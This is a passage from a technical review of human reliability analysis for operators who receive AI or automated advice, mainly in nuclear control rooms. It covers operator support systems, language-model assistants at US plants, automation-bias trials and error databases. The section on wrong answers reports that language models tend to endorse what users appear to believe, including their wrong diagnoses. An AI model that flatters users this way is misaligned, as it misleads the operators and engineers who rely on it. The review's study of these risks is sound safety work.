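Other industries could adopt parts of this approach. A control-room analyst could model the operator's response as a range of delays and strengths that depends on the situation, then simulate the same accidents with and without the aid. The delays would also help estimate Pt, IDHEAS-ECA's probability that the operator runs out of time. The Überlingen collision is also a reason to include any conflicting advice the operator receives, for example from a procedure or a supervisor.

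The response probabilities in these models do not transfer to AI advice, because they do not depend on whether the advisory is right. An analyst who used the U.S. figure of 62% for an AI diagnostic aid would have to assume that operators follow 62% of its wrong advice and reject 38% of its correct advice. In some experiments with other aids, participants followed wrong advice at rates near 62%, but that is a coincidence, because the radar studies did not test whether pilots recognise bad advice.

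Aviation can leave this out because developers test the advisories on so many encounters that obeying is nearly always safer than judging. For other aids, the earlier event tree implies that operators who always obey fail exactly as often as the advice is wrong, so obeying beats working unaided only if the advice error rate for that accident is below the unaided HEP. A collision-avoidance system has a narrow task and a few possible answers, so its error rate is comparatively easy to estimate by simulation, but an aid that diagnoses plant faults may have to deal with accidents that nobody has simulated.

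When advice meets this condition and time is short, designers can also automate the response. SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic research partnership, has studied letting the autopilot fly the advisories on all TCAS-equipped aircraft, as it already does on some Airbus models. The remaining human failure events would include disconnecting the autopilot at the wrong moment and flying with the advisories switched off. Michalski and Drozdowski found that 0.6% of airline flights over 14 days had TCAS in a mode that gives traffic alerts but no advisories, and they believe most of these were crew mistakes.

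## What is known about operator support systems in digital control rooms?

Support software in a control room may have to deal with any of a plant's many possible faults, whereas a collision-avoidance advisory covers a single hazard. The software can guide operators through procedures, rank alarms, diagnose faults and recommend actions. In most experiments on these systems the software gave correct support, so the results measure its benefit but cannot be used to estimate *f*, the probability that an operator follows wrong advice.

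### The work these systems take over and the work they add

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes two kinds of operator support from Idaho National Laboratory. The laboratory's computerised operator support systems assess the plant's state, diagnose faults and recommend responses, but leave the actions to the crew. Its computer-based procedures track the crew's place in the procedure, check that operators have the right component, do calculations and enable only the steps that fit the situation.

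*Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) uses an industry standard that sorts computer-based procedures into three types. Type 1 puts the text on a screen, Type 2 adds live plant data and checks whether a step's conditions are met, and Type 3 can also send commands to equipment. Adaptive procedures respond to the plant's state in real time.

| Support | Work it takes from the operator | Work it adds |
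|---|---|---|
| Computer-based procedures | Keeping place, finding data, evaluating steps | Managing screens, checking the evaluations, returning to paper if the system fails |
| Adaptive procedures | Choosing the procedure or steps that fit the plant's state | Understanding why the steps changed, noticing when they do not fit |
| Alarm prioritisation | Deciding which alarm to handle first | Noticing an important alarm with a low rank |
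| Fault diagnosis | Combining readings to find a cause | Comparing the diagnosis with the evidence |
| Recommended actions | Choosing an action or control setting | Checking the recommendation, keeping up as it changes |

An HRA analyst should drop the tasks that the support system takes over and give the tasks it adds their own error probabilities. Leaving out the added tasks would make almost any aid look safer than it is.

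French N4 reactors have used a system that selects the emergency procedure since the late 1990s. According to Fernandes and colleagues, crews had difficulty understanding its logic, and its strategy did not always fit the situation as they saw it. During a 1998 incident at the Civaux 1 reactor, operators took actions outside the prescribed procedure, which delayed them. Crews also showed signs of relying on the system too much, accepting its recommendations when in doubt. A risk model would need rates for both responses, which this experience does not provide.

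### Students running a simulated chemical plant

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested an AI support system with 47 chemical engineering graduate students who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. All had on-screen procedures, and about half also had AI recommendations. Each student worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In two, pressure control in a methanol tank failed, and the student had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand or switch to a backup supply. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. The student could not repair the fault from the control room and had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator worked on it.

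The AI system combined two models. A dynamic influence diagram links faults, readings and decisions by probabilities that change over time, and selects the action with the highest expected utility:

Expected utility of an action = the sum, over all possible faults, of P(fault, given the readings) × the utility of the action if that fault is present

The diagram identified the fault and the relevant procedure steps. If a step required a control setting, a reinforcement learning model trained by trial and error to correct that specific fault calculated the exact value. The screen showed this value only if it was within a range from the diagram. This check can catch a bad setting but not a wrong diagnosis, because the diagnosis also determines which model is active.

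Students with the AI reacted and recovered faster, chose more accurate control settings, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload, but the consequences for the plant were about the same in both groups. According to the paper's abstract, the AI increased situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. In the detailed results, however, the AI group scored lower on both questionnaires that measured it. An analyst who looked only at speed and workload would therefore have judged the AI too favourably.

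In the alarm flood, the students' accuracy with the AI fell and their workload rose. The recommended cooling setting kept moving up and down, so they had to adjust the control constantly while also handling alarms. People can accept correct advice and still fail because they cannot carry it out. These failures belong in the half of the event tree where the advice is right, but an analyst who counted only deliberate overrides there would miss them.

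Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's control settings as optimal and counted any departure from them as an error, so the experiment gave operators no chance to follow wrong advice. The same scoring would not work for an aid that is sometimes wrong, because it would penalise operators for ignoring wrong advice.

One student who ignored the AI and failed gave it a higher trust rating than a student who followed it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the first student thought in hindsight that the AI would have helped. Trust ratings collected after a session are therefore a poor substitute for measuring how much people relied on the AI.

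The researchers also used the plant, alarm and interaction logs to train a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations. It predicted failure in the alarm flood with 95.8% accuracy. But they used the students who had failed to identify which of its three states meant failure, so the model needs to be tested on new people before a plant relies on its warnings.

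In related work on the same plant, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, 2024) divided 92 people into four groups with different combinations of paper procedures, screen procedures, AI support and colour-coded alarm priorities. People with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated their procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups did. These ratings of perceived help do not provide error probabilities.

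Abbas and colleagues also cite a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used a system that identified the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. The system reduced errors by 25%. An analyst could enter this as a multiplier of 0.75, but only for a system as accurate as the one tested.

### When the support system is wrong

Taylor and colleagues made the operator support fail in a 2018 simulator study, which Fernandes and colleagues describe. Operators used the computerised procedures of the AP1000, a recent reactor design. In some trials the system evaluated a step wrongly, in others it lost the crew's place, and in others it failed completely and the crew had to return to paper procedures.

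The operators always checked the steps themselves, whatever the system indicated, but they still missed some of its wrong indications. These can be especially hard to notice when they match what operators expect to see. THERP's probability of 0.01 for failing to recognise an incorrect status may therefore be too low even for operators who do check, because they may check less well once the system has given an answer.

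Fernandes and colleagues describe these results without error counts, so their account gives no value for *f*.

Researchers at the Halden project are studying a wider range of failures. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) distinguishes elementary failures, such as programming errors or a loss of power, from systemic ones. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as its designers intended and still cause trouble, for example by hiding a broken component or working against another automatic system. Skraaning also lists misleading operator support among the problems with automation.

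In Halden's HAMMSAT experiments, single operators deal with systemic failures on a small modular reactor simulator. The programme for IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2025* (2024) included a second experiment in the series. The scenarios mainly concern automation that runs the plant, so they are weak evidence of how operators judge a recommendation, as is the 737 MAX crash.

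Operators might notice automation failures more easily if displays showed what the automation was doing and why, a design principle known as transparency. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three full-scope simulator experiments that tested this principle with licensed crews. In two of them, crews appeared to perform better when they could see how automatic controllers, interlocks and other component-level functions were working. The other experiment used automation that carried out whole procedures, which is closer to an AI aid. The benefit found for component-level functions does not establish that transparency also helps with that kind of automation.

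Evidence for transparency from other fields is also weak. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the leading transparency model, which the U.S. military developed for computer agents. More transparency only sometimes improved task performance, and its effects on workload and situation awareness were mostly small or absent. An analyst should therefore not lower *f* for a transparent display without testing operators on it.

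### EMBRACE: a method based on digital simulators

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) has built an HRA method specifically for digital control rooms. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis*, explain how it adds the probability of running out of time to the probability of a cognitive error:

HEP = FPtp + FPce

The time term is:

FPtp = 1 − Φ[ln(Ta ÷ Tr) ÷ 0.3403]

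Here Ta is the time available, Tr the time required, and Φ the cumulative standard normal distribution. The constant 0.3403 comes from the response times of crews in simulators of the APR1400, a Korean reactor. The formula assumes a lognormal distribution, which allows for a few crews that take much longer than usual.

FPtp is about 0.12 for the earlier crew that needed 20 minutes and had 30. The IDHEAS-ECA example gave 0.023, mainly because it assumed, for illustration, a smaller spread of response times.

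EMBRACE can represent the faster responses that Abbas and colleagues observed. If an aid shortens the required time from 20 minutes to 15, FPtp falls by 0.10, from 0.12 to 0.02. At the rates in the earlier event tree, following wrong advice adds only about 0.015. But with an hour available, FPtp is only 0.0006 even without the aid. Saving time would then reduce the risk by far less than wrong advice increases it, so the aid would do more harm than good unless it also prevented cognitive errors.

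For the cognitive term, the analyst breaks the procedure into "primitive tasks", each with an error probability from the simulator data. If the crew must verify an indicator (0.00011), diagnose a fault (0.00216), transfer to another procedure (0.00562) and operate a simple control (0.00184), the probabilities sum to 0.0097. The analyst multiplies the probabilities by weights for poor conditions, then multiplies the total by the probability that the crew fails to correct its error.

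One weight covers the support functions of the computer-based procedure. It is 2 for steps that lead to a procedure transition and 3 for steps that manipulate equipment, so poor support would raise the sum in the example to about 0.021. These weights are plausible for support that is missing or clumsy, but far too small for support that is wrong. If the system wrongly marks a condition as met and the crew can discover this only by verifying an indicator, a weight of 2 raises the error probability for that check from 0.00011 to 0.00022. The lowest *f* in the earlier experiments, about 0.15, is nearly 700 times higher.

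EMBRACE also replaces THERP's five levels of dependence with an equation for the probability of a second human failure after a first. The equation accounts for lost time, similar paths through the procedures, shared cues, added stress and whether the same crew is on duty. A shared cue adds 0.5 to the probability, so a second action with an HEP of 0.01 and no other source of dependence has a failure probability of 0.51, almost the same as under THERP's "high dependence". The equation would suit two actions that both rely on one AI message, except that it starts from a human failure and has no term for the message being wrong.

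### Are digital control rooms more reliable?

EMBRACE's values are lower than those in older methods for roughly similar tasks.

| Task | Older value | EMBRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the status of an item | 0.01 (THERP) | 0.00011 |
| Operating a simple control | 0.003 for selecting the wrong one (THERP) | 0.00184 |
| Diagnosis | 0.01 (SPAR-H) | 0.00216 |

The differences do not show that digital rooms are up to 90 times more reliable, because the older values are based partly on judgment and EMBRACE splits work into smaller tasks, so a procedure may contain many of them. EMBRACE also gives six kinds of check the same value, 0.00011, which suggests that the data are too sparse to distinguish them.

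A fair comparison needs similar crews and tasks in both kinds of room. Fernandes and colleagues cite one such comparison, a simulator study by Braarud and Svengren (2020) that found better performance with computerised procedures than with paper ones on several tasks, including checks of the reactor and turbine. The simulator's location also matters. Hall, Joe and colleagues (2022) note in *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory* that Halden's displays may be more advanced than those in U.S. plants, many of which mix analogue and digital equipment. INL built its own laboratory partly to reproduce these mixed rooms.

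The NRC wants data for IDHEAS-ECA on how self-checking, checking by colleagues and automation affect errors, and it asked INL to estimate these effects. For *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024) used two existing simulator databases, one of which contains 165 training records from digital APR1400 control rooms. In 11 of these runs, the computerised procedure system failed during a steam generator tube rupture. Such runs can show how well crews manage without the system, but not how they respond to wrong advice, because a crew that knows the system has failed is no longer following it.

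Park and colleagues rated how automated each procedure step was in a start-up scenario and tested whether the ratings were related to errors. This can show whether people make fewer errors on automated steps, but not what they do when the automation is wrong.

Reports from real plants do include misleading displays and procedures. In *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) analysed 59 events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2021 to 2025. In one event, an operator thought the symbol "O" on a valve display meant closed, when it meant open, and carried out the wrong step. In another, the procedure gave an outdated equipment location, and the operator had to search among cabinets that looked alike.

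Interface problems played a part in 22 of the events, and 19 of these (86%) also involved a procedural problem, compared with 27 of the other 37 (73%). The paper's abstract states that interface problems more than double the likelihood of a procedural deviation, but this claim is based on an odds ratio of 2.35. The ratio of the two percentages is about 1.2, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.24). Xiao and colleagues propose a combined PSF for interface and procedure problems, which is reasonable because the two often occur together, but its multiplier cannot be estimated from these data.

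They also tested six graduate students on 518 simulator tasks with deliberately confusing names and layouts. The students made 22 errors, a rate of 4.2%. There was no version of the tasks with clear labels for comparison, so it is unclear how many of these errors the confusing design caused.

In five of the plant events, a procedure or drawing disagreed with the equipment or its display, and all five involved a procedural problem. Plants report such a mismatch only if it contributes to an event, so the data would omit cases where operators noticed one in time. The five events therefore do not show that *f* is 1.

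## How reliable are operators who consult language-model assistants?

Unlike control-room aids, which deal with a fixed set of faults and procedures, a language model answers whatever its user types. Most U.S. nuclear plants now use language models. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) cites an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum report that companies had offered AI to nearly all of the country's 94 reactors that year and that most had accepted.

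### What the assistants do at U.S. plants

The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the Californian company Atomic Canyon developed with industry groups, became available to the whole US nuclear fleet in August 2026. Its Knowledge Assistant uses regulatory guides, standards and technical reports to answer questions, and its Operating Experience Assistant finds records of relevant past events, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Nuclearn, another supplier, has more than 65 US partners, and its products help plants prepare regulatory paperwork and find past solutions to similar problems. At Diablo Canyon in California, which has used Atomic Canyon's software since 2024, the goal is to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*.

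IEEE Spectrum stressed that humans oversee both suppliers' models and that the models are kept out of plant operations. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep making operating decisions for a very long time (quoted in Chinese in IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI*, 2026).

*Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, March 2026) lists AI-assisted plans for degraded components among NIVA's three initial uses. According to Nuclear Engineering International, NIVA's next function is a troubleshooting assistant that will diagnose equipment problems alongside plant engineers, and Atomic Canyon plans a restricted pilot for late 2026. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes research at Argonne National Laboratory that goes further, combining a fault-diagnosis tool with generative AI to present the diagnosis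 clearly to operators.

| Use | Example | Where an error could enter a risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | NIVA's two current assistants | A wrong setting or missed requirement in a work plan |
| Maintenance support | NIVA's planned troubleshooting assistant | Equipment that is already faulty when an accident starts |
| Advice to the control room | Argonne's research system | The crew's diagnosis or action during the accident |

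Errors in the first two rows are often easier to correct, because a colleague can review the plan and technicians can test the equipment afterwards. But these errors can also disable several components at once. Suppose technicians set a pump wrongly once in 1,000 times. If their errors on two redundant pumps are independent, they disable both once in a million times. If the errors come from using the same wrong answer for both pumps, they disable both close to once in 1,000 times. A shared assistant could also give the same wrong answer at several plants.

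### What counts as a wrong answer?

Errors are harder to define for a language model than for an alarm, which is wrong if it sounds without a fault or stays silent during one. A language model may give ten steps, nine of them correct, or give a correct procedure but omit the warning that it does not apply in the plant's current state. A workable definition for HRA is that an answer is wrong if acting on it would cause the human failure event in the risk model. Under this definition, an answer with a wrong document number may count as right, and one with a single missing step may count as wrong. Because the definition depends on the event, analysts have to estimate the advice error rate separately for each one.

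An assistant's error rate also depends on the user. People tend to consult an assistant when they are unsure, so their questions may be harder than those in a test set. Their questions may also contain their own mistakes. For example, an engineer who asks why a sensor has failed is already assuming that its reading doesn't indicate a real leak. The assistant may not correct this assumption, because language models' answers tend to match what users appear to believe.

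An operator's error can make the assistant's error more likely, which reverses the usual direction of dependence. Suppose engineers misdiagnose a fault 5% of the time and then ask the assistant to check. If it endorses 10% of their wrong diagnoses, 0.5% of all diagnoses are wrong and endorsed. If it endorses 60% because the engineers reveal what they think, the figure is 3%. An analyst who tested the assistant only with neutral questions would miss this increase.

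A language model can also answer the same question differently on different occasions. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, two engineers who ask the same question separately will both get a wrong answer only 1% of the time, and when only one does, the disagreement would warn them. If the model instead always gives the same wrong answer to one question in ten, asking twice gives no protection. Testers can distinguish the two cases only by asking each question repeatedly.

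Finally, a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. NIVA's answers include citations that staff can check, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The citations help if staff open the cited documents, but participants in the alien-medicine puzzles often accepted wrong recommendations even though they could check the reasons on the same screen.

### Models that guess and models that decline

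Models differ greatly in how often they guess when they do not know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this as the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it does not answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

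These percentages leave out the questions a model gets right, so they are not advice error rates. To see their effect, suppose two assistants each know the answer to 70% of an operator's questions. One guesses on 59% of the rest, and the other on 4%. Operators follow 30% of wrong answers and succeed whenever they reject one, as in the earlier event tree. They wrongly override 2% of correct answers, and fail 5% of the time when they get no answer and work unaided.

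| | Guesses on 59% | Guesses on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong answers | 17.7% | 1.2% |
| "I don't know" | 12.3% | 28.8% |
| Operator fails | 7.3% | 3.2% |

Operators do worse with the first assistant than they do alone, and better with the second. Yet both assistants would have an advice error rate of 30% if the analyst counted every missing answer as wrong advice. Counting a missing alarm as an error is reasonable, because operators may take silence to mean that all is well. But an assistant that answers "I don't know" gives the operator a reason to look elsewhere, so that answer needs its own branch in the event tree.

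The firm's test covers general factual questions. An assistant that searches plant documents before answering might guess less often, so a plant would have to measure the rate of guessing on its own questions.

### Doctors who received wrong chatbot advice

Medicine has the closest measurements of how professionals respond to chatbot advice. In a randomised trial that Stein cites, GPT-4 assistance raised accuracy in a chest pain scenario from 47% to 65% for one patient group and from 63% to 80% for another. These averages do not separate right from wrong advice, so they give no value for *f*, the probability of following wrong advice.

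In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group saw the original advice, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors added for three of the cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

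The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 21.

The effect on the altered cases was probably about twice as large, because the other three cases had the same advice in both groups. If the whole difference came from the altered cases, the score on those fell by 28 points, from about 85% to 57%. No group worked without advice, so the estimate of *f* depends on how well the physicians would have done alone. If the original advice gave them no benefit, *f* was 1 − 57/85, or about 0.33. If it raised their scores by about 17 points, as in the chest pain trial, they would have scored about 68% alone, and *f* was about 0.16.

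Both values are near the low end of the range for older aids, so this trial gives no sign that fluent answers mislead people more than a wrong ECG reading does. It is weak evidence on that comparison, though, because the physicians had recently learned to be critical of AI, and half of the altered group's cases contained errors, which may have made them suspicious. The score also gave credit for reasoning, whereas a risk model requires data on whether the final decision was wrong.

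### Can a model pass the reactor operator exam?

A plant might argue that an assistant is safe to consult if it knows as much as a licensed operator. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested a model against that standard. They used 14 of the NRC's Generic Fundamentals Examinations, given between 2015 and 2021, with a total of 697 four-choice questions on components, reactor theory and thermodynamics. Human candidates needed at least 80% to pass an exam, without rounding up.

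Hwang and colleagues chose Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to run on a single workstation, because many utilities do not let plant documents leave their own networks. The unmodified model answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed none of the 14 exam papers. They then trained it on 3,577 other exam questions with worked explanations from a stronger model, and let it search engineering handbooks. In the best configuration, it passed 8 papers and answered 79.8% of the questions correctly.

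That result may be slightly inflated. The researchers removed training questions whose wording matched an exam question, but about a tenth of each exam consisted of modified versions of older questions, and the originals could remain in the training data. The researchers did not test larger models, so the result provides little evidence about them.

The exam also omits the subjects that matter most in an emergency, which are emergency operating procedures and technical specifications (the plant's legally binding operating limits). Besides this exam, licence candidates had to pass a written exam on their own plant and an operating test.

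Even a complete exam would measure only the model, but a PRA needs the probability that the operator and model fail together. If each misses 20% of questions and their errors correlate at 0.41, the figure Shi and colleagues found, both get the same question wrong about 11% of the time. The operator may also reject the model's answer when only the model is right.

The model's exam score could at most supply the advice error rate. With a rate of 0.20 and an *f* between 0.15 and 0.65, operators would follow wrong advice in 3% to 13% of cases, not counting cases where they reject correct advice. The same exam score could therefore accompany very different human error probabilities.

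### More time, less checking

Staff who use an assistant to search documents usually have hours or days, whereas most experiments on automation bias give people seconds or minutes. HRA methods generally treat ample time as a favourable condition, but Stein argues that slow review brings its own risks. Stein is writing about regulators and analysts who use AI to review safety documents, but the argument applies equally well to plant engineers who do similar work.

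Stein accepts that slow review has advantages. Several people usually look at a submission, and having to write down the reasons for a decision makes them engage with the evidence. But after months of mostly correct answers, reviewers may begin to take the absence of a warning from the AI as evidence that nothing is wrong. They also have a strong incentive to accept a summary of a long technical submission instead of reading the original. If the AI does the routine checks, staff get less practice in the skills they need to notice its errors.

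Adding reviewers may not help if each assumes that someone else has checked. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students did no better than students working alone.

Stein also uses a military case to show how an organisation can weaken human checks. In 2003, operators of the U.S. Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the shootdowns to unwarranted trust in the system, which training had encouraged by putting too little emphasis on independent verification. The case supports the claim about training, but it is not evidence about slow review because the operators had to decide quickly.

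The argument is plausible, but analysts cannot yet derive a number from it. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear review is limited because few organisations use AI for it on a large scale. Nobody has shown how much *f* rises after a year with a reliable assistant, or whether it rises faster than the assistant's errors decline.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

A near miss in the U.S. military shows how an AI error can get past several people when nobody knows there is AI output to check. Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe the case in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN article based on unnamed sources. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept it. Some of the sources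 said that aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board.

Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, a format that military officials trust. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

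The analyst made a commission error if evidence against the chatbot's answer was available, but it is unclear from the story whether it was. The officials who received the report saw what looked like a colleague's finding, so they were not knowingly deciding whether to follow or override AI advice. A risk model would need a separate event for passing on the wrong answer, and later readers' chance of catching it would depend on whether the report disclosed its source.

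If an engineer at a plant copied an assistant's answer into a work order, a supervisor might approve it as the engineer's own judgment. Labelling AI-generated passages would at least show the supervisor which parts to check.

The officials' last check worked, so the case also supports giving some credit for recovery. One incident is not enough to determine how much credit, because the story does not say how many reports were AI-assisted or how many errors officials missed.

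### No measured rate for nuclear operators

No published study appears to have measured how often nuclear operators fail when they consult a language model. The online notes on AI in nuclear plants reported none in April 2026, and none of the main developments since then provides this measurement. NIVA's six-month pilot involved plant staff, but neither Austin's presentation nor the launch announcement includes error counts. Hwang and colleagues tested a model without an operator, and Qazi and colleagues tested physicians.

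Training simulators are an obvious place to measure the rate. Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are already adding AI to them for training and analysis, according to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*. Instructors could estimate *f* for the people and tasks in question by planting wrong answers and recording what crews did.

Until someone does this, an analyst has to borrow estimates of *f* from other aids and professions, and 0.15 to 0.65 is a reasonable starting range. The advice error rate has to come from tests of the particular assistant on the plant's own questions, including leading ones. The rate at which operators reject correct answers is even less certain, because the trial with planted errors did not measure it.

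## Where can error rates for AI-advised work come from?

To estimate *f*, the probability of following wrong advice, an analyst could search the databases that nuclear HRA already uses or collect new data, instead of borrowing a range from studies of students and doctors.

### Three databases and what they count

IDHEAS-DATA is the NRC's collection of human error data from plant records, simulators, laboratory experiments, other industries and expert panels. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra sort these results into 27 tables. Three give base error rates, 17 show how other conditions change those rates, and the other seven cover subjects such as completion times, dependence and recovery. In one entry, pilots who read back messages from air traffic control made errors 3.6% of the time when a transmission had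 five key items, and more than half the time when it had over 20.

The other two databases hold records of licensed crews in simulator training. The NRC developed SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application), and KAERI, the Korean institute behind EMBRACE, developed HuREX (Human Reliability data Extraction). *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) explains how analysts turn records from both into error probabilities.

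| Database | Whose errors | What counts as one opportunity | Who records the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDHEAS-DATA | Anyone from students to plant operators | Whatever the original study counted | NRC staff, from publications and records |
| SACADA | Crews in training | A training objective, which may cover one instruction or a few procedure steps | Plant staff, including the operators |
| HuREX | Korean crews in training | A "primitive task", such as reading a value or closing a valve | HRA experts, from videos and logs |

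An analyst cannot move an error rate from one database to another because databases count opportunities for error in different units. SACADA has 14 training objectives for a steam generator tube rupture with a stuck valve, while HuREX splits the same kind of event into far more tasks. A wrong diagnosis counts as one failure in both, but in HuREX it is divided by a much larger number of opportunities.

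In their draft, Xing and colleagues advise analysts to verify the entries before using them, because nobody had checked them independently. NRC published the final version, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, in January 2025 and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* that July.

### What they hold on automation and advice

IDHEAS-DATA has no separate table for automation or decision aids. Studies of them would fit best in the tables on system transparency and on human-system interfaces. The NRC uses those tables to derive weights, which are ratios of error rates. A ratio measured on one advised task applies poorly to another.

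The NRC's way of splitting error rates also understates large rates, though it has little effect on small ones. If a task requires both understanding and decisionmaking, the NRC divides the task's error rate equally between those two functions unless the source suggests otherwise. Suppose 60% of people follow a piece of wrong advice. Each function gets 0.30, and IDHEAS-ECA recombines them as 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, which is below the original 0.60.

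One entry in IDHEAS-DATA describes a situation similar to receiving wrong advice. In a simulated loss of feedwater, ten crews had to start feed-and-bleed cooling before the steam generators dried out. Two of the three level indicators stuck just above the threshold for starting, although the real level could fall to zero. Seven crews failed. Because there were only ten crews, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is wide, from about 35% to 93%. A complicated procedure also kept the crews busy, so the indicators may not explain all seven failures. Still, given this result, a very low *f* for trained crews is hard to defend without data.

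In SACADA scenarios that the plants classed as anomalies, crews performed unsatisfactorily on 8 of 69 diagnosis tasks (12%) and 1 of 92 decisions (1%). An unsatisfactory mark in training does not always mean that the crew would have failed as a risk model defines failure. The rates also combine crews who had misleading information with crews who did not.

HuREX has much more data on simple tasks than on diagnosis. Park and colleagues list 1,594 checks for abnormal readings but only 12 diagnoses, with no errors in either. Their statistical estimate of the error rate for diagnosis is 0.0385, with a 95th percentile of 0.145. EMBRACE's value of 0.00216 for diagnosing a fault is much lower, so it cannot rest on these 12 trials alone.

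HuREX also shows how often crews corrected their errors, which an analyst needs for the recovery term. In digital control rooms, crews corrected 15 of 27 errors in gathering information and 10 of 77 in carrying out actions. They made only one error in interpreting the situation, the category that includes diagnosis, and did not correct it.

Kim and colleagues assume that the procedures and interface in the event being analyzed match those in the HuREX simulators. If they differ, the analyst has to study the effect of the difference and adjust the error probability. Adding an AI aid creates such a difference, even for the same crew at the same plant. But HuREX records whether an indicator had failed, and KAERI could add a similar field for wrong advice.

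### How many trials would be enough?

If the true failure probability is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. The 1,594 faultless checks in HuREX therefore show only that the error probability is below about 0.002. For the 12 diagnoses, the exact bound is 0.22.

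To show that operators follow wrong advice less than once in 1,000 times, researchers would need about 3,000 trials with wrong advice and no failures. If the advice is wrong 1% of the time, collecting those trials in normal work would take about 300,000 advised decisions. A control room with 100 such decisions a day would need more than eight years to make that many.

Most analysts do not need to show that *f* is as low as 0.001, because it is probably far higher. Only a plant that claims its operators catch practically all wrong advice needs 3,000 trials with wrong advice. To measure a value around 0.3 to within 10 percentage points, researchers need 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.96 ÷ 0.1)², or about 81, such trials. If 1% of the AI's advice is wrong, collecting them takes about 8,100 decisions. Researchers can measure the advice error rate separately by testing the AI without operators, which is usually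 much cheaper.

The figure of 81 depends on the trials being independent, but some crews check everything and others check little, so responses within a crew are correlated. If 20 crews each receive wrong advice four times and the correlation within a crew is 0.2, the 80 trials provide as much information as 80 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 50 independent trials.

### Planting more wrong advice

Researchers can save time by planting wrong advice in a simulator. If each of the 20 crews makes ten decisions in a session and gets wrong advice on four, the researchers have their 80 trials after 20 sessions. But crews will probably be more wary of an aid that is wrong 40% of the time than of one that is wrong 1% of the time, so the measured *f* would be too low for the more reliable aid.

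Researchers could instead plant a single error late in a long run of good advice. This is closer to real work, but each crew then provides only one trial, so 80 trials require 80 crews, more than most research programmes can recruit. Researchers also have to keep crews from telling one another about the planted error. A compromise is to use both designs and compare how often crews follow the first planted error with how often they follow later ones. If they follow the first much more often, that rate is the better guide to how crews behave with a reliable aid.

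The planted errors should also resemble the AI's own. An arbitrary wrong answer on an easy case is easier to reject than a plausible one on a case that is hard for everyone. The best source is real mistakes the AI made during testing.

### Students and simplified simulators

Students are easier to recruit than licensed operators, and a simplified simulator costs less than a replica of a control room. Idaho National Laboratory uses both in its Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP). Park and colleagues report results for 36 students and 36 licensed operators from Korea on two simulators. Rancor is a very simple model of a plant, and the Compact Nuclear Simulator is more complex. Adding up the errors in their data gives these rates:

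| Simulator | Students | Licensed operators | Students ÷ operators |
|---|---|---|---|
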